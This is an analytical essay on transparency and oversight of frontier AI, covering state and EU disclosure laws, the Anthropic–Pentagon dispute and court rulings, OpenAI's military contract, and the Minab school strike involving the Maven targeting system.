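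The law allows a developer to redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is useful because readers can see that something is missing and roughly why, and if a disaster follows, there is a dated record of what the company knew at the time.

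But nobody outside the company routinely receives that full text, and no official has a standing right under SB 53 to read it. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public will see only anonymised totals of these incidents. To get the unredacted documents, the attorney general would have to open an investigation. He would first need a reason to do so, and the evidence for it might be in the redacted passages. Protected disclosures by employees are one way he could get that evidence.

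The threshold may also leave some very capable models outside the definition of a frontier model, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But California counts the computing power that went into any earlier model on which a developer builds, so fewer models may fall outside the definition than this disclosure suggests. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could use the definition to avoid doing so. Outsiders could not easily contradict its claim, because they have overestimated training compute before.

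**New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's whole safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original clause is a good model for other legislatures because it separates what the public may read from what a regulator may read, and protecting trade secrets from competitors doesn't require withholding them from the attorney general.

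Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Mintz's *AI Washington Report, August 2026 Edition* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require them, and contrasts this with the "disclosure-only regimes" of California and New York. An auditor can compare a company's published framework with what its staff actually do, which readers of the framework cannot do. How much outsiders gain will depend on who gets the auditor's full findings, and on whether the auditor may disclose that the company refused to show it something.

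Voluntary audits should arrive sooner. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says a committee of each company's board reviews the audit reports and enforces any fixes. The accord has no other formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". A conscientious board could use the reports well, but the accord does not appear to give the public or a regulator access to them. Illinois' requirement will also remain if the companies change their minds, unless Congress removes it. OpenAI has proposed that federal law adopt the three states' rules and then override them, while strengthening CAISI, according to the Institute for Security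 and Technology (2026). One national standard would be simpler, but outsiders would then depend on a federal government that has so far been less open than the states.

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the strongest claim to the full text of developers' safety documents. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. Those that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. The public may get only summaries, which leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

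Signatories may not redact the versions they send to the AI Office, unless national security laws that apply to them require it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power under the Act to demand documents, evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, and fine a developer that refuses access. The national security exception could become important as American agencies do more of the testing. If the NSA classifies a model's score on the agency's benchmark, an American developer could not lawfully share it with the AI Office, and the report it sent there would lack some of the best evidence about the model's hacking abilities.

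### Europe and the Mythos models

Europe's experience with Mythos suggests that legal powers can matter less than access. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, and the hacking abilities that alarmed Washington were just as relevant to European banks and hospitals. But the EU's rules apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it is not clear that sharing one with a closed group of partners counts. The Commission's power to demand access was also still months away, so it had to wait for Anthropic to offer. Anthropic did so in June, but the American export-control order cut off that access within days.

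For those months, the Commission was an outsider. It could read what Anthropic published and ask questions, but it could not test whether the model was as dangerous as the company claimed or whether European systems were vulnerable to it. Britain had no comparable law but did better because it had an institute that the developers already worked with. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, soon after the order ended.

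The American framework may make the problem worse. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If none does, European regulators would see a new model only after Washington and its chosen partners had finished with it, perhaps only when it went on sale. They could still enforce the law then, but it would be too late to advise European hospitals on preparing for the release. The answer may well be in the seven pages that the White House has declined to publish, so European officials, like Protect Democracy, depend on an American judge or another leak to learn it.

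## Military uses of AI

European regulators will eventually see most new models, because companies want to sell them in Europe, but outsiders may never see what an army does with one. Armed forces do not disclose their targets, rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force) or most of their test results, because an enemy who knew any of these could plan around them. Outsiders cannot repeat the work either. Security experts could try the Amazon researchers' method on rival models, but nobody can rerun an air strike with the intelligence that officers had at the time.

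Even the company that supplies an AI model may see very little of how the military uses it. Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources to help officers choose and coordinate attacks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used its AI, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) explains that when a model reaches the military inside another company's product, a private agreement between the two companies may contain the terms of use. The developer's own contract with the government may then not settle how soldiers use the model.

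### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He gave the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told it to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

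In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's two exceptions to military use of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He objected to the surveillance in principle. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but he considered current AI too unreliable and wanted proper oversight first.

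Michael replied that the law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, the department had offered to acknowledge those rules in writing and to give Anthropic a place on its AI ethics board. But the department would not promise a company in writing that it would give up ways of defending the country. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Anthropic said the offer included legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

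Michael's better argument, which he made to Pirate Wires, was that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. He had already raised the example of a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. A contract that required a human decision in every case could lead to deaths in that situation. Anyone can weigh this argument because it depends on what might happen, not on classified information.

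Outsiders could also largely assess the disagreement about surveillance. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", DW reported. But government agencies may lawfully buy bulk data on Americans from brokers, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. Parnell may have been sincere but meant something narrower by "mass surveillance" than Amodei did.

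Neither side accused the other of having already misused Claude. On the day of the designation, Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the military had run into the two limits, but added, "I can't say what their plans are" (CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Each side wanted final authority over uses that had not yet arisen. Amodei thought Congress should eventually settle the matter and that, until it did, the people who built the model were good judges of what it could do reliably. His claim about reliability is fair, but it gives a company no special authority to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept.

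The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to comply and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk. Officials also considered using the Defense Production Act to compel the company. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since a military can depend on a product while distrusting its maker.

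Hegseth announced the designation that Friday in a post on X, reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Jacob_Peacock, 2026). He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and required it to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

Critics could see without classified evidence that the "supply chain risk" label fitted Anthropic badly. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the federal definition, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Hegseth's stated complaint was that Anthropic would not accept his terms. Former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the designation a "category error" in a letter to Congress. The most plausible defence is that a supplier who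 disagrees with an operation might switch off its model halfway through, but Amodei had promised to help with a smooth transition, and Hegseth was willing to rely on Claude for another six months. Anthropic went to court over the designation in March.

### The contract that OpenAI described

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines against using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company quoted several paragraphs of the contract and described its "safety stack", the filters and other controls that it runs. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, so that OpenAI could check for violations. On 2 March, OpenAI published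 further terms about surveillance.

Outside lawyers could draw some conclusions from these excerpts, but not others.

| Term OpenAI disclosed | What lawyers could conclude | What they could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes", under named surveillance laws | The government decides first what is lawful | How the contract holds the government to those laws if they change |
| No direction of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control | The department can rewrite its own policy | Whether the old policy would still bind it |
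| No "intentional" surveillance of Americans | Data that turns up incidentally may not count | Whether the contract defines surveillance |
| OpenAI controls the safety stack | The stack could block a forbidden use as it happens | Which term prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use |

The first two rows draw partly on Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports Bullock's view that the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but that nobody could say how firm the limits were without the full text. Tillipman took a similar view and added that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract. If it was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, the standard rules for settling disputes would not apply unless the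 parties had written them in. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called some of the terms of OpenAI's contract "weasel words" (EFF). Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract excluded the NSA, as OpenAI had announced (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). Carson was guessing about wording he had not read, and he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. In the same article, Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said: "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract."

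OpenAI gave two reasons for not publishing its entire contract. It said that government rules barred it from doing so because the system was classified, and Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Critics cannot fairly blame a company for obeying a secrecy rule, but they can ask why it won't share language that the rule allows. OpenAI had already published several paragraphs, so the rule evidently left it some choice.

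Mulligan gave a stronger answer on substance, arguing that usage policies guarantee nothing by themselves and that Anthropic had relied on them because its classified models had weaker built-in safeguards. In a later paper, Tillipman (2026) partly supports her, finding that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety stack might restrain the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic had wanted. But this makes the safety stack the main protection, and outsiders cannot examine it. Sam Altman had also told OpenAI's employees that they did not get to make operational decisions.

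The critics were right on at least one point. When an X user asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report describing purchases of such data by the government, including the Defense Department. The terms of 2 March explicitly cover commercially acquired personal information. Tillipman attributes the change to the public backlash rather than any formal legal review, so people who had read only excerpts seem to have improved the contract.

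More of the paperwork emerged in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept (2026) published a heavily redacted document in which the department sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Such a term would matter a great deal because refusing requests is one of the safety stack's main functions. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the final agreement does not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. The Pentagon may have sent the wrong file, or OpenAI may be mistaken. A copy of the signed page, with everything else redacted, would settle whether the final agreement includes the term.

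### What outsiders can learn about testing

Contracts limit how the military may use a model, but they don't determine how well it performs. When the four companies won their contracts in 2025, reporters asked the Pentagon's AI office whether anyone had vetted the models first. An official replied that the office was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

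Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made an argument that did not depend on the official's answer. Armed forces have long required independent evidence that a critical system is safe and does what its maker claims. In her view, public evaluations of the four companies' models showed that the models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds. Proper testing also takes much longer than the department took to award the contracts. She also argued that limiting the models to office work would not remove the danger, because small errors in routine tasks can feed into intelligence and then into decisions that kill civilians.

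Khlaaf's argument has gaps. The evaluations covered commercial versions, but Anthropic has built custom models for national security customers, and all the leading models have improved enormously since 2025. A model that is too unreliable to choose a target alone may still be useful to an analyst who checks its work. The contracts were for prototypes, and the official said the department would assess risks as it went along. Still, her argument puts the burden on the Pentagon to show that it has tested the systems it uses in war. Anthropic told the same reporters that Claude was the model least likely to hallucinate, or make things up, on a public leaderboard, but a ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough.

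Amodei later agreed with her about the most dangerous use, writing that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. His opinion carries weight because holding to it meant turning down business. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) adds that AI companies lack mature methods for testing models for high-stakes national security work. If so, the test results kept secret from critics may be less conclusive than officials imply.

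The Pentagon's written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is public. The directive, last revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The passage OpenAI quoted from its contract cites the directive as requiring rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment. However, the directive largely does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides.

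Hegseth's January memo weakens these assurances. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board could apparently waive its testing rule. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for realistic trials. Outsiders can tell from this what the department now permits, but not whether the board has waived anything.

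The size of the office that oversees weapons testing is also public. Congress created the office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to oversee whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, and a major weapons programme cannot normally enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. In 2025 Hegseth cut the office by about half, to 46 people. The armed services run most of the tests and the office supervises them, so Khlaaf's view that the cut "speaks for itself" is not quite right. But the cut does limit how many systems anyone independent of the buyers can examine closely, and a prototype agreement capped at $200 million may never reach the stage at which the law requires the director's report.

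The Pentagon could say more without helping an enemy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing with reporters while refusing to discuss sensitive details. "I owe it to people to talk about this," he said. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' raw weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since officials could then test the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic said it does not share them.

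### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

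The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran for the strike on a school in Minab. Weapons analysts who examined fragments from the site identified an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. By early March a preliminary military review had also concluded that the United States was probably responsible, and some Pentagon staff had known it within hours. The government had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September. The outside analysts were right because the missile left physical evidence that the Pentagon did not control.

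AI's part in the strike was much harder to establish, and people on both sides reached conclusions early. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, stated in March that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", had caused the error. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-written. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* more cautiously described a targeting system as "reportedly implicated". Both entries had some basis in press reports. *The Washington Post* had reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war, and *Air Force Times* reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications. But those reports concerned the campaign as a whole and did not show what part, if any, the software had in the strike on this school.

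Others were just as quick to say that AI was not to blame. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude had not drawn up lists of targets in Iran. An essay summarised in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* argued that critics were blaming the wrong thing, because an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military facility. Futurism reported that US officials had told *The New York Times* that the strike was ultimately "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI. Because that conclusion did not depend on the findings, it gives outsiders very little information.

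In June Amodei admitted that Anthropic did not have the facts about the strike either, saying in an interview reported by The Next Web (2026), "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies and that he thought a human had made the final decision. He was probably right about the human decision, since the military's own procedure calls for one, but he was vouching for it without knowing exactly how the models had been used.

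The best evidence so far came in September, when officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation spoke anonymously to reporters. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed new construction going back almost a decade. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The wrong entry then went into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

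Officials also blamed the way people used the software. With Maven, staff could do work on target lists in minutes that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, though such reviews were not mandatory and might not have caught the error.

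Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company gave Maven the ability to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. That suggests the earlier version could not do what some users assumed it did.

Both early verdicts were partly wrong. Claude did not cause the error in the way the OECD entry implied, because the false classification was years old and people had failed to correct it. Those who cleared the AI were also too quick, since the investigators count overreliance on it among the causes. The published account does not establish whether Claude, some other part of Maven or a person moved the school up the list. The officials who gave that account were describing their own institution's failure, under limits on what they could disclose,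 and the Pentagon has not released their report.

Outsiders made a judgment in March that has held up better. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights. But commercial satellite images, which anyone can examine, show walls separating the school from the base by 2017 and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Human Rights Watch did not need to know what the AI had done, because commanders must check their targets whatever software they use.

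The Pentagon could clarify much of what remains unclear by disclosing whether Maven's AI ranked the school and whether officers could see how old the intelligence was. The answers might reveal some of the software's limits, but Palantir has since changed the software, and the answers would not identify any other target. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation.

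## Courts and legislators that review secret evidence

The Pentagon has kept its report on the Minab strike from the public, but a judge or a congressional committee might still read it. Courts have for decades heard cases in which one side holds evidence that the other may not see, such as disputes over security clearances, frozen bank accounts and foreign takeovers. Their methods differ in who reads the secret evidence and how much the affected person learns.

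### How judges handle evidence that one side cannot see

Some judges decline to review the security judgment. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines because the Navy refused him a security clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board reviewing his dismissal could not decide whether the refusal was justified. Officials had to predict whether Egan might betray a secret, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to make such predictions. The board could still check that the Navy had followed its procedures, which included telling Egan the reasons and letting him answer.

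This deference protects secrets completely, but a mistaken judgment stands as long as officials follow the required procedures. Government lawyers have also cited *Egan* in disputes unrelated to clearances. The Court set one limit in *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year as *Egan*. A former CIA employee said the agency had dismissed him for being gay, and the Court let him bring constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the director's discretion.

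Alternatively, the judge can read the evidence in private. The Supreme Court did not require this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading case on state secrets. The widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash had asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Court upheld the refusal even though no judge had read the report. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, accepting that details of how the B-29 worked could have been sensitive in 1953.

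In 1974 Congress gave judges explicit power to inspect documents withheld under the Freedom of Information Act, so a judge could read the seven-page AI testing framework that Protect Democracy has sued to obtain. But a judge who reviews documents alone gets only the government's account of what they mean. The court that approves intelligence wiretaps authorised surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, four times without hearing from anyone on his side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and the judges had no way of knowing what the FBI had left out.

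The affected party is often best able to spot such errors, and the *Ralls* case gives it a chance to do so. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. In 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them, on the advice of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The government owed it notice, the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut that evidence before the decision. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence, so it could have rebutted everything it was shown and still lost on the rest. The parties settled in 2015, before any court learned whether that would have happened.

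Judges can also ignore the secret evidence and decide on the public record. When TikTok challenged the 2024 law that would ban it unless its Chinese parent company sold it, the government filed classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The D.C. Circuit and then the Supreme Court, in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), upheld the law without relying on that material. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had left it out. The procedure was fair to TikTok, and anyone can check the reasoning. However, the judges had to give considerable weight to the government's predictions. The government had admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, and the Supreme Court relied on the risk that China would collect data on some 170 million American users. Under this method, a government with strong secret evidence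 but weak public evidence could lose a case it ought to win.

British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearances who read the secret evidence and argue against the government on behalf of the person affected. Once they have read it, they can't normally discuss the case with that person, so an advocate who learns that a witness placed a suspect in Leeds on a certain day can't ask him where he was. *AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned men under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The House of Lords held that each man must learn enough of the allegations against him to give his advocate effective instructions, however strong the secret evidence. Lawyers call this giving the gist. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European Court of Human Rights had already ruled that way, and he thought the rule might destroy the control order system. The government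 revoked some of the orders, including AF's, rather than disclose the gist. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and then his post.

The European Union's top court puts the burden of proof on the authority. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman the United Nations had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to him in 2008, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him a second time, holding that at least one of the stated reasons must be specific and have a solid factual basis, which judges must check for themselves. An authority may withhold secret evidence, but the judges will then decide without it. This standard is demanding,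 but the 2013 ruling came after the UN had already removed Kadi from its list in 2012, eleven years after adding him. The standard also works badly when the evidence belongs to another country's intelligence service, because the authority defending the decision may never have seen it.

### The lawsuits over Anthropic's designation

None of these methods got much use in the two lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, because the government based its case on its own judgment rather than on secret evidence. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes after the company refused to drop its two limits on military use of Claude. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), lets an excluded supplier petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic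 filed that petition on 9 March 2026 and challenged the other designation in a federal district court in California the same day.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
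| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in late 2026 | Designation set aside | Exclusion in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the evidence in the California case. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government filed its entire record publicly and offered no evidence that sensitive information had stopped it from warning Anthropic. In the D.C. case, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no sealed filing up to late August. Lin's order does not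 name the military operation that the two sides had fallen out over, but according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit press reports identifying it as the capture of Maduro.

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic learned of the memo only after it had sued. Its chief science officer and its head of public sector work then said under oath that a model does not change once the Pentagon has it, and that the company cannot access it, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. Michael repeated the claim on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. The government never disputed the company's account. This is good evidence for the approach in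 *Ralls*, since a serious error disappeared about two weeks after people who understood the technology had the chance to respond to it.

The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found no articulable reason to suspect that the company would sabotage its own model. She also compared what officials wrote with what they did. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Outsiders can make the same comparison without secret information, though it isn't conclusive and Lin did not rely on it alone. Hegseth also lacked the risk assessment that the Pentagon's own rules required from its intelligence under secretary. Lin ruled that he had misapplied the statute, retaliated against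 Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. By then the government had abandoned the claim about deployed models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain tasks and could supply new versions.

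Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he held that its motives did not matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" to cover any deliberate change to what a product does, whatever the purpose. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this reading on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier who can withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk in battle even without intending sabotage. That risk is real, but every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could exclude any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anyone can follow this disagreement because it concerns the meaning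 of a published law.

The two courts also disagreed about when a company must be heard. Lin relied on *Ralls* and on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese technology company, the unclassified evidence before labelling it a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing after the designation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them. Hegseth had declared the matter urgent, and the country was at war. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have taken a week to hear objections first.

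Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against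 Lin's first order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), written soon after that ruling, reported no further action there.

### Committees and inspectors general

Unlike judges, members of Congress can ask questions without waiting for someone to sue, and they control funding. The House and Senate intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, and the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon. Members receive classified information because voters elected them, without the vetting that officials undergo, but their staff need clearances.

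Legislators who are given access to secret information may still be unable to judge it. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the warrantless surveillance programme. He then sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Most members would be in the same position with an AI evaluation, since they would need an engineer to tell them whether a test score was alarming.

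Members who object to what they hear have few ways to tell the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971. But their colleagues can still punish them. Both chambers have procedures for releasing classified information against the president's wishes, but the majority can choose to release only the secrets that suit it. In 2018 the House Intelligence Committee used its procedure to publish a Republican memo criticising the Carter Page surveillance. President Trump approved the release, and Democrats objected that the memo was misleading.

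Legislators who review secret evidence can usually only hint at it in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Few people could tell what he meant until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Act had never authorised this collection. Wyden's warning was accurate, but for two years the public had too little information to evaluate it.

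Congress has received incomplete information about AI. Before excluding a supplier under the statute in the California case, the defence secretary must send the relevant committees a discussion of the milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters with no such discussion, and Lin's order mentions that Congress did not ask for more. The head of the NSA briefed Senator Mark Warner on Mythos, but the public got only Warner's summary. Jeffrey Kessler would not confirm to a House committee who had raised concerns before the June order. The public does not know whether any committee has read the White House's testing framework.

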